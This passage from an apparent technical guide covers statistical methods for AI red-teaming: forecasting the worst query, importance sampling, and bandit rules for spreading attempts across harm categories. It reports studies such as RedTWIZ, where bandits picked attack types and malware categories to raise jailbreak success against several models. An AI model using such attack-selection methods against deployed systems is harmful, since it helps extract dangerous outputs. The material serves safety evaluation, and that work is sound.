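| 0.0000013 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

At a probability of 0.0001, plain sampling still costs less than half as much as importance sampling. A team that pays experts to grade replies might choose importance sampling anyway, because the experts would read 256 replies instead of 28,999. But training also needs a program that can recognise the event, and for harmful advice that program is a judge that can make mistakes.

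### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may care less about the average query in a category than about the worst one that its users will send. Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast from a much smaller test how likely that worst query is to draw a harmful reply. They measure the probability $p$ that each test query draws a harmful reply, take the ten highest, and convert each to a score $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Among the most dangerous queries, the score should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to the number of queries that users will send.

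Suppose that the most dangerous query in 100 has a failure probability of about $10^{-6}$ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of about $10^{-4}$. Between the two, $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a failure probability of about 0.002 and the worst in 100,000 about 0.017. A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would almost certainly find no failures, and so would not show that the risk grows with the number of queries.

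Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some misses were very large, which raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

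Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in for harm in general, because measuring the real probability by repeated sampling took too much compute. Importance sampling can estimate the real probability with less compute. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a query above a given level of risk, and the predictions were close. However, they seem to have put rewordings of the same request in both groups, which would make the task easier than predicting requests on new subjects.

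The forecasts can also help to divide a budget. Jones and colleagues considered a red team choosing between a cheap model and a better one, costing 10 to 100 times as much, to write its attacks. Forecasts based on a small sample from each correctly identified which model would find the more dangerous query in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. They were right 79% of the time when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100. A team might compare harm categories in the same way, but nobody appears to have tested that. The forecasts also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, which won't be true of attackers who learn from their failures.

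### What changes in the split

Importance sampling works inside a category, so it doesn't replace the rules for dividing attempts among categories. It changes one of the numbers they use. If each weighted attempt in category $h$ is worth $g_h$ plain ones, the variance per attempt falls by a factor of $g_h$, and the Neyman split for expected harm becomes

$$n_h \propto \frac{W_h v_h S_h}{\sqrt{g_h}} .$$

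Suppose the team achieves a gain of 15 for weapons help, in the middle of the range that Angell and colleagues report, and uses plain sampling for the other harm categories.

| Category | Attempts, plain sampling | Attempts, importance sampling for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 134 | 158 |
| Fraud | 300 | 356 |
| Self-harm advice | 355 | 421 |
| Biological weapons help | 211 | 65 |

The standard error of expected harm falls from 0.047 to 0.040, and the number of attempts allocated to weapons help falls by more than two-thirds. If measurement is the only goal, a better way of measuring the most severe category therefore reduces the amount of testing it receives.

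The effect is larger for a team that wants the same relative precision in every category. Reaching a relative standard error of 20% took about 26,500 attempts with plain sampling, nearly 25,000 of them on weapons. With a gain of 15, the weapons category would take about 1,700 attempts and the whole programme about 3,200.

The gain is much smaller where failures are common. For harassment, which has a failure rate of 0.20, each weighted attempt would be worth only four plain ones, even with a perfectly balanced proposal that failed half the time. These figures assume that the gain for single queries carries over to the whole category, which it will not if most of the variation is between queries. They also leave out the resources needed to build the proposal, which a team should count before moving any attempts.

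### What a team needs before it can use the method

Importance weights require the exact probability of each reply under both the system and the proposal. A developer has these probabilities for its own models, and anyone can calculate them for models with published parameters, but an outside tester who sees only the text of a chatbot's replies can't. Weighted ensemble sampling needs less access, since the program only has to pause and continue replies, but Liu and colleagues got their best results by reading the model's internal values. Importance sampling doesn't suit attempts by human testers, because nobody knows the probability that a particular expert would think of a particular prompt.

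The judge must be reliable, and importance sampling makes its rare mistakes stand out more. In the balanced proposal above, a real failure has a weight of 0.002 and a refusal has a weight of 1.998. Wrongly flagging one refusal therefore counts as much as 999 real failures and triples the estimated rate in a run of 1,000. On average, the judge's errors cause the same bias as they do with plain sampling, so drawing more replies from a harmful proposal does not remove it.

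The team must also state which inputs the rate describes. Angell and colleagues used fixed lists of queries and suggest that modeling ordinary users would be a valuable next step. They also give formulas for conversations with several turns and for models that reason before they answer, but they tested only single replies without reasoning. Agents may fail after dozens of steps, so estimating their failure rates would mean multiplying more ratios, which would give the weights more chances to become unreliable.

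### New failures as a by-product

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimating the probability of rare events from exploring what they are like. Importance sampling also produces examples of failures, which can be useful. Yang and colleagues suggest that the replies with large weights may show how a system is most likely to fail. Angell and colleagues confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimated rates produced harmful replies after fewer ordinary tries.

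But a proposal that works well for measuring the failure rate works poorly for discovering new kinds of failure. In the example with two kinds of failure, the ideal proposal would put the instructions in a story 80% of the time, because the system does. A team looking for new failures would gain little from seeing more stories after the first. It would rather find a third kind of failure, even one so rare that it hardly affects the rate.

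The proposal distribution also tends to reflect what its builders already know, because they need examples of failures, or at least a measurable sign of them, to make it sample failures more often. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for failures can become an importance sampler if someone can calculate how likely it was to try each input. Most red-teaming programs don't record these probabilities, so nobody can reweight their successes.

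## Bandit methods for choosing the next category

A bandit method is a tool for finding failures that uses the results so far to choose the category for each new attempt. It moves attempts towards whatever the team has decided to reward, and the choice of reward usually matters more than the choice of method. In the worked example, a reward of one point per failure sends most attempts to harassment, while a reward in proportion to severity can put nearly the whole budget into biological weapons help.

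### The bandit problem and regret

Bandit methods are named after slot machines, once called one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different unknown rates, and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the basic problem. In each round, a program picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, and the aim is to collect as much reward as possible. For a red team, the arms are harm categories, each round is one attempt, and the simplest reward is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one.

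The usual measure of a bandit method is its regret, the reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. Let $\mu_h$ be the average reward in category $h$, $\mu^*$ the largest of these averages, and $h_t$ the category of attempt $t$. The regret after $n$ attempts is

$$R(n) = n\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mu_{h_t} .$$

In the worked example, the best category for collecting failures is harassment, where 1,000 attempts would produce 200 failures on average. An equal split produces about 80, so its regret is 120.

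To keep regret low, a program must both explore (try categories with little data) and exploit (return to categories that have produced many failures). The three best-known methods balance the two differently. This section compares them using the earlier pilot, in which 10 attempts per category produced two harassment failures, one fraud failure and none in the other categories.

### Epsilon-greedy

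The simplest method is to exploit most of the time and explore at random:

1. With probability $1-\epsilon$, choose the category with the highest observed failure rate.
2. Otherwise, choose a category at random, with equal chances for all.
3. Make the attempt, update that category's failure rate, and repeat.

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the next attempt after the pilot goes to harassment with probability 0.925 and to each other category with probability 0.025. If that attempt is on harassment and draws a safe reply, the observed rate for harassment drops from 2 in 10 to 2 in 11, which is still the highest, so the probabilities stay the same. After nine more safe replies in a row, harassment would tie with fraud at 1 in 10.

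A random attempt produces 0.08 failures on average and a harassment attempt produces 0.20, so 100 random attempts produce about 12 fewer failures than 100 harassment attempts would. With a constant $\epsilon$, a tenth of the attempts are always random, so this loss grows in proportion to the budget. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* describes a version in which $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/3}$, so that the regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts.

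Random exploration also ignores what the program has learned. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in two of five. The second is almost certainly worse than the first, but the third could easily be better. Epsilon-greedy still explores the second and third equally often.

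### Upper confidence bounds

The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, gives each category the benefit of the doubt. After $t$ attempts in total, $n_h$ of them in category $h$, it calculates

$$\mathrm{UCB}_h = \hat p_h + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_h}}$$

and makes the next attempt in the category with the highest result. The first term is the observed failure rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as attempts in the category accumulate. A category can therefore come first because it has failed often or because the team has hardly tried it.

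The table works through three rounds after the pilot, supposing that the first two attempts both draw safe replies.

| Attempts so far | Harassment | Fraud | Self-harm advice | Weapons help | Next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.059 | 0.959 | 0.859 | 0.859 | Harassment |
| 41 | 1.004 | 0.962 | 0.862 | 0.862 | Harassment |
| 42 | 0.956 | 0.965 | 0.865 | 0.865 | Fraud |

In the first row, the score for harassment is $0.2 + \sqrt{2\ln 40/10} = 0.2 + 0.859$. The bonus of 0.859 is more than four times the observed rate, so two safe replies are enough to move the next attempt to fraud. With small budgets, UCB therefore behaves much like an equal split. Over 1,000 attempts in the worked example, the scores are equal at roughly 560 attempts for harassment, 209 for fraud, 122 for self-harm advice and 109 for weapons help. That split produces about 136 failures, compared with 80 for an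 equal split and 200 if every attempt goes to harassment.

UCB guarantees that expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, but the guarantee is of little use for budgets of this size. Under the version used in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019), the expected regret in the example is at most about 1,140 failures. Even a team that made all 1,000 attempts in the worst category would lose only 199.

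### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling dates from 1933, when William Thompson proposed it for clinical trials. It keeps a Beta belief about each category's failure rate, of the kind used earlier for old scores, and takes these steps:

1. Draw a plausible failure rate $\tilde p_h$ for each category from $\text{Beta}(a_h, b_h)$.
2. Make the next attempt in the category with the highest draw.
3. Add 1 to that category's $a_h$ if the system failed, or to its $b_h$ if it did not.

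Starting from flat priors, the pilot gives beliefs of $\text{Beta}(3,9)$ for harassment, $\text{Beta}(2,10)$ for fraud and $\text{Beta}(1,11)$ for each of the others. Three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Harassment | Fraud | Self-harm advice | Weapons help | Choice and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.09 | Fraud, safe reply |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Harassment, failure |
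| 3 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.01 | Harassment |

After the first round, the belief about fraud becomes $\text{Beta}(2,11)$, and after the second, the belief about harassment becomes $\text{Beta}(4,9)$.

Thompson sampling chooses each category with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. Right after the pilot, those probabilities are about 63% for harassment, 25% for fraud and 6% for each of the other two. In the three-option example from Russo and colleagues, it picks the first option 82% of the time, the third 18% and the second almost never, because it explores only where there is a reasonable chance of finding something better.

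In CART, Zhang and colleagues test every risk category once, then use Thompson sampling to choose the next ones. They like the method partly because it has no exploration setting, such as $\epsilon$, to tune. It does need a prior, however, which can matter a great deal once the team adds severity.

### Rewards weighted by severity

If a failure earns its severity instead of one point, the average reward per attempt is $v_h p_h$.

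| Category | Reward of 1 per failure | Reward equal to severity |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fraud | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Self-harm advice | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Biological weapons help | 0.001 | 1.00 |

The best category is now biological weapons help. If the reward also included each category's share of usage, the best category would be fraud, which has the highest expected harm per conversation. That reward would suit a team looking for the failures that do the most harm in ordinary use, but not one worried about a few determined attackers.

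To use severity in Thompson sampling, the program multiplies each draw by $v_h$ before comparing them. The draws in the first round above become 0.21, 1.30, 0.60 and 90, so the attempt goes to weapons help instead of fraud. The program will keep returning there for a long time. Starting from a flat prior, the expected failure rate after $n$ clean attempts is $1/(n+2)$, so the expected reward is

$$\frac{1000}{n+2} .$$

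The expected reward for weapons help stays above fraud's 0.50 through nearly 2,000 attempts without a failure. A rule that always chose the category with the highest expected reward could therefore make all 1,000 attempts on weapons help without seeing a failure. Thompson sampling does slightly better because its random draws sometimes favor another category. But even if the system never gave weapons help and the team already knew the rates in the other three categories, Thompson sampling would still assign about 810 of the 1,000 attempts to weapons.

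At the true rate of 0.001, this is the right choice for the stated reward. But the bandit would behave almost the same way if the true rate were zero, because 1,000 attempts are too few to distinguish the two cases reliably. The team would also learn almost nothing new about the other categories.

UCB has a different problem with severity. Its formula assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the team has to divide the severities by 1,000. The average rewards for weapons help and fraud are then 0.001 and 0.0005. The uncertainty bonus would be larger than that difference until each category had more than 100 million attempts, so the program would divide any realistic budget almost equally among the categories. The team could instead multiply each category's bonus by its severity, but weapons help would then get 997 of the 1,000 attempts and every other category would get one.

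False alarms can also make a severity-weighted bandit favor a category. The judge described earlier, which wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, would raise the apparent reward for weapons help from 1 to about 11 per attempt. In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) chose their judges mainly for precision (the share of flags that are correct) because false alarms would mislead the program that planned their attempts.

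### Informed priors

A red team can keep weapons help from absorbing the budget by starting with a more realistic prior than the flat one. Russo and colleagues suggest building a prior from past cases that resemble the new case, and a red team can use old scores for this. In their simulations with three options whose success rates were typically 2% or less, flat priors slowed learning and increased regret compared with realistic priors.

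However, a lower prior mean may not be enough. With a $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ prior, the expected reward for weapons help falls to fraud's 0.50 after $2000a - (a+b)$ clean attempts.

| Prior for weapons help | Expected failure rate at the start | Clean attempts before the expected reward falls to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{Beta}(1, 1)$ | 0.5 | 1,998 |
| $\text{Beta}(1, 99)$ | 0.01 | 1,900 |
| $\text{Beta}(1, 999)$ | 0.001 | 1,000 |
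| $\text{Beta}(0.1, 99.9)$ | 0.001 | 100 |

The second prior's expected failure rate is 50 times lower than the first's, but both take about the same number of clean attempts to fall to 0.50. The last two priors have the same expected rate, but one takes ten times as many clean attempts to fall to 0.50 because it counts as 1,000 earlier attempts rather than 100, so new results change it more slowly.

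The last prior also has a drawback. At the true rate of 0.001, 100 attempts on weapons help find no failures about 90% of the time. The program would then usually switch to fraud, even though weapons help is the best category by the program's own reward. With a budget of 1,000 attempts, the prior largely determines how much testing a very rare and very severe failure gets, and the results do little to correct it.

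A prior can also help when the system changes during the test, for example because the developer adds a safeguard. Russo and colleagues describe a version of Thompson sampling that lets old results fade. Before each update, it moves every belief a fraction $\gamma$ of the way back towards the prior:

$$a_h \leftarrow (1-\gamma)a_h + \gamma\bar a_h, \qquad b_h \leftarrow (1-\gamma)b_h + \gamma\bar b_h ,$$

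where $\bar a_h$ and $\bar b_h$ are the prior's pseudo-counts. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the belief never rests on more than about 100 attempts' worth of results. This lets the program notice that a repaired category has become safe or that a safe one has become worse. Combined with a flat prior and a severity of 1,000, though, it would keep the expected reward for weapons help above 9 forever, however many clean attempts the team made.

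### Floors and caps

A team can also limit the bandit directly with a floor, which guarantees each category a minimum share of the attempts. Patil and colleagues give a simple way to add a floor to any bandit method. Before each attempt, the program checks whether any category has fallen behind its guaranteed share. If so, the attempt goes to the category furthest behind. Otherwise, the bandit chooses. The guarantee holds throughout the run, so every category still has its share if the team has to stop early.

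If the team gives each category at least 10% of the attempts and rewards failures by severity, weapons help gets at most 700 attempts instead of 1,000, and the probability of finding a failure there falls from 0.63 to 0.50. Many teams would accept that drop in exchange for 100 attempts on self-harm advice, which find at least one failure with probability 0.87, and 100 on fraud, which almost certainly find several.

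A floor on attempts per category has no effect if the bandit would have explored that much anyway. With a reward of 1 per failure, UCB already makes more than 100 attempts in every category of the example. Patil and colleagues show that regret grows in proportion to the budget when the floor requires more exploration than the bandit would do on its own. But regret measures only lost reward, and a team sets a floor because it cares about something the reward leaves out, such as whether an update has made a neglected category worse.

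A very small minimum probability of selecting each category does little to help find rare failures. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) keeps every option's selection probability at 1% or more. Over 1,000 attempts, that minimum guarantees the weapons-help category about 10 attempts on average, which would find a failure about 1% of the time.

A cap keeps any one category from taking too much of the budget. Once a category reaches its cap, the program removes it from the list and chooses the category with the highest draw among those that remain. If weapons help had a cap of 400, the other 600 attempts would go mostly to fraud and self-harm advice, whose average rewards of 0.50 and 0.40 are close.

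Top-two Thompson sampling limits the share of attempts that any one option receives in the long run. Russo (2016) designed it in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* to find the best option rather than to collect the most reward along the way. The program samples from its posterior distribution until two different options have ranked first, then picks one of the two at random. If both are equally likely to be picked, the best option gets half the attempts in the long run. Ordinary Thompson sampling eventually gives the leading option nearly all of them, so it takes a very long time to confirm that no other option is better.

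This version would suit a team that wants to know which category has the highest expected harm per attempt. Russo proves that, with a fair coin, confidence in the right answer grows at least half as fast as with the best possible rule. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) also recommends it as a small change to ordinary Thompson sampling that tests the competitors more often. It doesn't make rare failures easier to observe, so 1,000 attempts would still not settle whether weapons help or fraud comes first in the example.

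### A test on airline tasks

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested severity-weighted bandits on an agent that handles airline bookings. The test used 70 scenarios from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent with booking tools serves a simulated customer. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. The agent failed if its actions or the final state of the booking did not match the reference answer.

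Each scenario had a fixed severity score. A task that called for an irreversible action scored 5, and a change that involved a payment or a confirmation scored 4. Other changes scored 3, and requests for information scored 1. The goal was to maximize the total severity of the failures found.

The researchers recorded 824 trials, between 6 and 17 per scenario. They then replayed these trials to compare ways of choosing the next scenario, shuffling the order and repeating the comparison 30 times. As an upper limit they used an oracle, an imaginary tester who knows every recorded result in advance and picks the most severe failures first. The table shows each method's total severity as a percentage of the oracle's.

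| Method | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | 24.9 | 26.4 | 37.0 | 81.2 |
| Epsilon-greedy, failure rate only | 66.5 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 99.9 |
| Epsilon-greedy, weighted by severity | 82.1 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 99.9 |
| Thompson sampling, weighted by severity | 81.8 | 77.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |
| The same, with scenario features | 86.1 | 79.7 | 90.1 | 99.7 |

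The version in the last row also used facts about each scenario, such as whether it involved a payment. After every trial, it fitted a model to all the results so far and predicted the failure rate of every scenario, including those it had not yet tried. It added each prediction to that scenario's prior as if it were the result of two extra trials.

With 50 trials, this bandit method found 3.5 times as much total severity as equal turns did, mainly because it spent less of the budget on scenarios that never failed. Of the 70 scenarios, 24 never failed in any recorded trial. Equal turns spent 34% of the budget on those 24, while the bandit spent 2.8%.

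Severity-weighted epsilon-greedy reached 82.1%, so most of the gain did not depend on Thompson sampling. The scenario features clearly improved on plain Thompson sampling only up to 100 trials, when the program had few results of its own. Thompson sampling clearly beat severity-weighted epsilon-greedy at 300 and 500 trials, where epsilon-greedy wasted attempts on random exploration. By 700 trials, 85% of the recorded total, all the bandits had found nearly everything, and even equal turns had found 81%.

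These results are encouraging for a team with a small budget, but the problem was much easier than the one in the worked example. About 42% of the recorded trials were failures, so a few tries usually showed whether a scenario was worth repeating. Severities ran only from 1 to 5, so no scenario could dominate the way one with a severity of 1,000 does.

A scenario is also much narrower than a harm category. It is a single task with fixed wording, and its trials differ only through random variation in the agent's and customer's replies. A category such as fraud contains many different requests, so a bandit that selects it again must still select which request to send.

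The total severity also counts every repeat of the same failure in full. With 50 trials, equal turns tried 50 different scenarios once each, and about 22 failed. The best bandit found about 44 failures, but it could return to scenarios that had already failed, so these may have come from far fewer than 44 scenarios. A developer who wants to know how many tasks need fixing might prefer the result from equal turns. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones. They also warn against treating a scenario as safe because the bandit has given it few trials. Failure rates calculated from a bandit's results call for similar caution because they are generally biased.

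### A test on malware categories

Horal and colleagues tested bandits on categories closer to those a red team would use. They entered RedTWIZ, an automated red-teaming system, in an Amazon competition on the safety of coding assistants. The system's requests fell into ten categories related to malicious software, including ransomware, spyware and phishing. In one experiment against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they compared four ways of choosing the category.

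| Method | Success rate | Largest category share | Smallest category share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | 84% | 10.3% (several) | 8.9% (vulnerability exploitation) |
| UCB | 85% | 11.6% (trojan horses, worms) | 8.7% (several) |
| Thompson sampling | 86.5% | 26.8% (ransomware) | 3.3% (adware) |
| Epsilon-greedy | 87.5% | 24.2% (worms) | 2.4% (network attacks) |

The researchers chose epsilon-greedy for the competition because it had the highest success rate, but the differences are too small to support that choice. The rates are consistent with 200 attempts per method, the number used in their other comparisons. If that was the number here, epsilon-greedy had seven more successes than equal turns, a difference of 3.5 percentage points, or about one standard error. The differences among the three bandit methods are even smaller.

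Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling both concentrated their attempts, but on different categories. Epsilon-greedy gave worms 24.2% and ransomware 11.3%, while Thompson sampling gave worms 10.5% and ransomware 26.8%. Both faced the same model, so early luck probably explains much of the difference. Some types of attack didn't use the category list, and the category shares suggest that each method chose a category in only about 124 to 153 attempts, or about 12 to 15 for each of the 10 categories. With that few attempts, UCB's bonus for uncertainty is so large that the method almost has to split them equally.

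Bandits made a much larger difference when they chose among seven types of attack. After 200 attempts divided equally among the types, each method made 200 more against each of three models.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

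On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Thompson sampling raised the success rate by 41.5 points, about nine standard errors. On the other two models the gains were only 5 to 7.5 points, because equal turns already succeeded about four times in five. Even there, Horal and colleagues preferred UCB for choosing attack types, because it kept using a wider range of them with little or no drop in success rate.

These results suggest that a team with a fixed budget may gain more by letting a bandit choose how to attack within each category than by letting it choose the category. The team can learn from results which attacks succeed, and a bandit that favors those attacks within a category doesn't take attempts away from a severe category just because failures there are rare. The team can then set the split among categories itself, using floors, caps or one of the earlier rules.

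## Looking for new failures rather than repeats

When a red team first finds that a role-play prompt makes the system write phishing emails, the developer learns about a weakness. The next few dozen examples help the developer fix it and check the fix. The hundredth adds almost nothing, but an ordinary bandit algorithm that earns one point per failure is rewarded as much for it as for the first. A team that wants new failures can instead reward only the first example of each failure mode, or distinct way of failing.

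With this reward, the return from a category falls as the team searches it. Suppose the failure rate of 0.20 for harassment comes from ten modes that each appear in 2% of attempts. After $n$ attempts, the average probability that the next one shows a new mode is $0.20 \times 0.98^n$. The first 100 attempts produce about 20 failures, which cover about 8.7 of the ten modes. The next 100 produce another 20 failures but only about 1.2 new modes. After about 262 attempts, another harassment attempt is less likely to show a new mode than a first attempt on biological weapons help, where the failure rate is 0.001. A reward for novelty therefore moves effort towards rare failures even before the team considers severity.

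### A split fixed in advance

Bernard Koopman studied the same kind of diminishing returns for the US Navy, which needed to divide its effort when searching for an enemy submarine or a downed pilot. He described the work in a 1946 report and reworked part of it in *The Theory of Search* (1957). *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives the model step by step.

A ship travels a path of length $L$ through an area $A$ and can see a strip of width $W$. If the path consists of $N$ short pieces placed at random, each piece passes over the target with a probability of about $WL/(NA)$. They all miss it with probability

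$$\left(1 - \frac{WL}{NA}\right)^N \approx e^{-WL/A} .$$

Red-team attempts can overlap, just as a ship searching for a target can cross water it has already searched. More attempts therefore never guarantee finding a given failure mode. If each attempt independently finds it with probability $\lambda$, then $n$ attempts all miss it with probability $(1-\lambda)^n$, or about $e^{-\lambda n}$ when $\lambda$ is small.

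Let $\pi_h$ be the probability that category $h$ contains an undiscovered failure mode, $\lambda_h$ the probability that one attempt finds it if it exists, and $s_h$ its severity. The simplest model allows at most one such mode per category. The team then chooses the $n_h$ to maximise the expected severity of what it finds,

$$\sum_h s_h \pi_h \left(1 - e^{-\lambda_h n_h}\right), \qquad \sum_h n_h = n .$$

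One more attempt in category $h$ adds about $s_h \pi_h \lambda_h e^{-\lambda_h n_h}$. If that amount were larger in one category than in another that also gets attempts, the team could do better by moving an attempt between them. At the best split, the marginal return therefore has the same value $\mu$ in every category that gets attempts. Solving for $n_h$ gives

$$n_h = \frac{1}{\lambda_h}\ln\frac{s_h\pi_h\lambda_h}{\mu}$$

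if $s_h\pi_h\lambda_h$ is greater than $\mu$. Otherwise the category gets nothing, because even its first attempt would return less than an attempt elsewhere. The team adjusts $\mu$ until the attempts add up to $n$.

Harassment might have $s = 1$, $\pi = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, while biological weapons help might have $s = 1{,}000$, $\pi = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.005$. The first attempt is worth 0.045 on harassment and 0.5 on weapons help, so the team starts with weapons help. After about 482 attempts, the value of another attempt on weapons help has fallen to 0.045, and the team starts using one attempt in every 11 on harassment. With 1,000 attempts, harassment gets about 47 and weapons help about 953. If a weapons failure exists, this split finds it with probability 0.99, compared with 0.92 for an equal split.

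Severity has much less influence here than under the earlier rules, because it enters only through a logarithm. Raising the severity of a weapons failure from 1,000 to 10,000 shifts about 42 attempts to weapons help. Even if a weapons failure were no worse than an insult, weapons help would still get about 827 attempts, because testers would soon have few new harassment failures left to find. $\pi$ has similarly little influence, so a team can be wrong by a factor of ten about either number without changing this split much.

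The ease of finding a failure has a less obvious effect. The next table changes only $\lambda$ for weapons help.

| $\lambda$ for weapons help | Harassment attempts | Weapons attempts | Chance of finding a weapons failure that exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 453 | 547 | nearly 100% |
| 0.005 | 47 | 953 | 99% |
| 0.0005 | 8 | 992 | 39% |
| 0.00005 | 45 | 955 | 5% |

In the first row, 1,000 attempts are more than enough for both categories, and the team should probably use some of them elsewhere. As the weapons failure gets harder to find, attempts first shift from harassment to weapons help. When the failure becomes very hard to find, some shift back, because the first attempts on harassment now return more than additional attempts on weapons help. Weapons help still gets most of the budget in the last row, but only because the example has no third category to spend it on.

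A team can estimate $\lambda$ by having testers attack a model with a known weakness and counting how many attempts they need to find it. There is no similar test for $\pi$, which is a judgement about failures nobody has seen.

Koopman found that a searcher with two regions gains nothing by replanning after a failed search. According to Engler, extra effort brings the totals to what they would have been if the searcher had planned for the larger amount from the start. But Koopman's target is in exactly one of the regions, whereas an AI system can have failures in several categories or in none. Suppose the team makes its 47 attempts on harassment and 953 on weapons help and finds nothing. The probability of an undiscovered harassment failure falls from 0.9 to 0.46, and that of a weapons failure from 0.1 to about 0.001. Another attempt is now worth about 0.023 on harassment and 0.005 on weapons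 help, although the original plan treated them as equal. A red team should therefore review its split as results come in.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Koopman's split needs guesses about failures that nobody has found. A team can instead use the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt will show a new failure mode. This is the number of modes seen exactly once, divided by the number of attempts so far. If 200 attempts on fraud show 12 modes exactly once, the next attempt has about a $12/200 = 6\%$ chance of showing a new one.

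To see why this works, let $p_j$ be the probability that an attempt shows mode $j$. The mode is missing from the first $n$ attempts and appears in the next with probability $p_j(1-p_j)^n$. It appears exactly once in $n$ attempts with probability $np_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$. Adding up over all modes and dividing the second quantity by $n$ gives

$$\text{chance of a new mode} = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^n, \qquad \text{average estimate} = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1} .$$

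The two are nearly equal. The average estimate is slightly too high, but never by more than $1/n$.

A single estimate can be much further off. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, give an error bound that holds for any set of modes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true chance is no more than

$$(1+\sqrt 2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

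above the estimate. For 200 attempts and 95% confidence this margin is 36 percentage points, so the bound allows a true chance as high as 42%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 255,000 attempts.

The usual error is smaller than this worst case. In *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) simulated a program with 20 equally common defects. After 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true chance of meeting an unseen defect averaged 7.7%. They recommend the estimate as a cautious upper bound for deciding when to release software, but it is an upper bound only on average. In the same simulation, it was below the true value 43% of the time.

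Software testers also use the estimate for fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to try to make another program crash. *STADS* (2018) describes a run in which the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path through the program's code was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after 24. New paths include any that lead to a new crash, so the estimate also gives an upper limit on the chance of discovering one, even if the run has not yet produced a crash.

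This idea could be useful for requests for help with weapons, where the team may see no failures. The usual estimate would then be zero, for the same reason that a pilot with no failures gives a variance of zero. If the team groups all the replies, including the safe ones, it can at least tell whether the system is still producing new kinds of reply. That is informative only if a harmful reply would fall in a group of its own.

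### Good-UCB

Bubeck and colleagues combine the Good–Turing estimate with the uncertainty bonus of an ordinary upper-confidence-bound bandit. They designed the method, Good-UCB, for a power system with more than 100,000 possible accidents, where operators have only minutes to simulate the dangerous ones. In red-teaming terms, the program first tries each category once. At each later round $t$, it calculates

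$$\frac{U_h}{n_h} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4t)}{n_h}}$$

for every category and makes the next attempt where the result is highest. Here $U_h$ is the number of modes seen exactly once in category $h$ and never in any other category. The constant $C$ sets the size of the bonus.

The table shows a possible state after 200 attempts in each category, with $C = 0.5$, the value Bubeck and colleagues used in their main simulation.

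| Category | Failures | Modes seen once | Estimated chance of a new mode | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 40 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Fraud | 20 | 12 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Self-harm advice | 4 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Biological weapons help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

An ordinary bandit with one point per failure would favour harassment, but Good-UCB chooses fraud because most of the harassment failures are repeats. If the next fraud attempt repeats one of the 12 modes the team has seen once, 11 such modes remain and the estimate drops to $11/201$, or 0.055. A new mode would raise it to $13/201$, or 0.065.

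For the regret result, Bubeck and colleagues compare Good-UCB with an oracle that always knows which category has the highest chance of showing something new. With $K$ categories and $t$ attempts, Good-UCB finds fewer modes on average by at most

$$17\sqrt{Kt\ln t} + 20\sqrt{Kt} + K + K\ln(t/K) .$$

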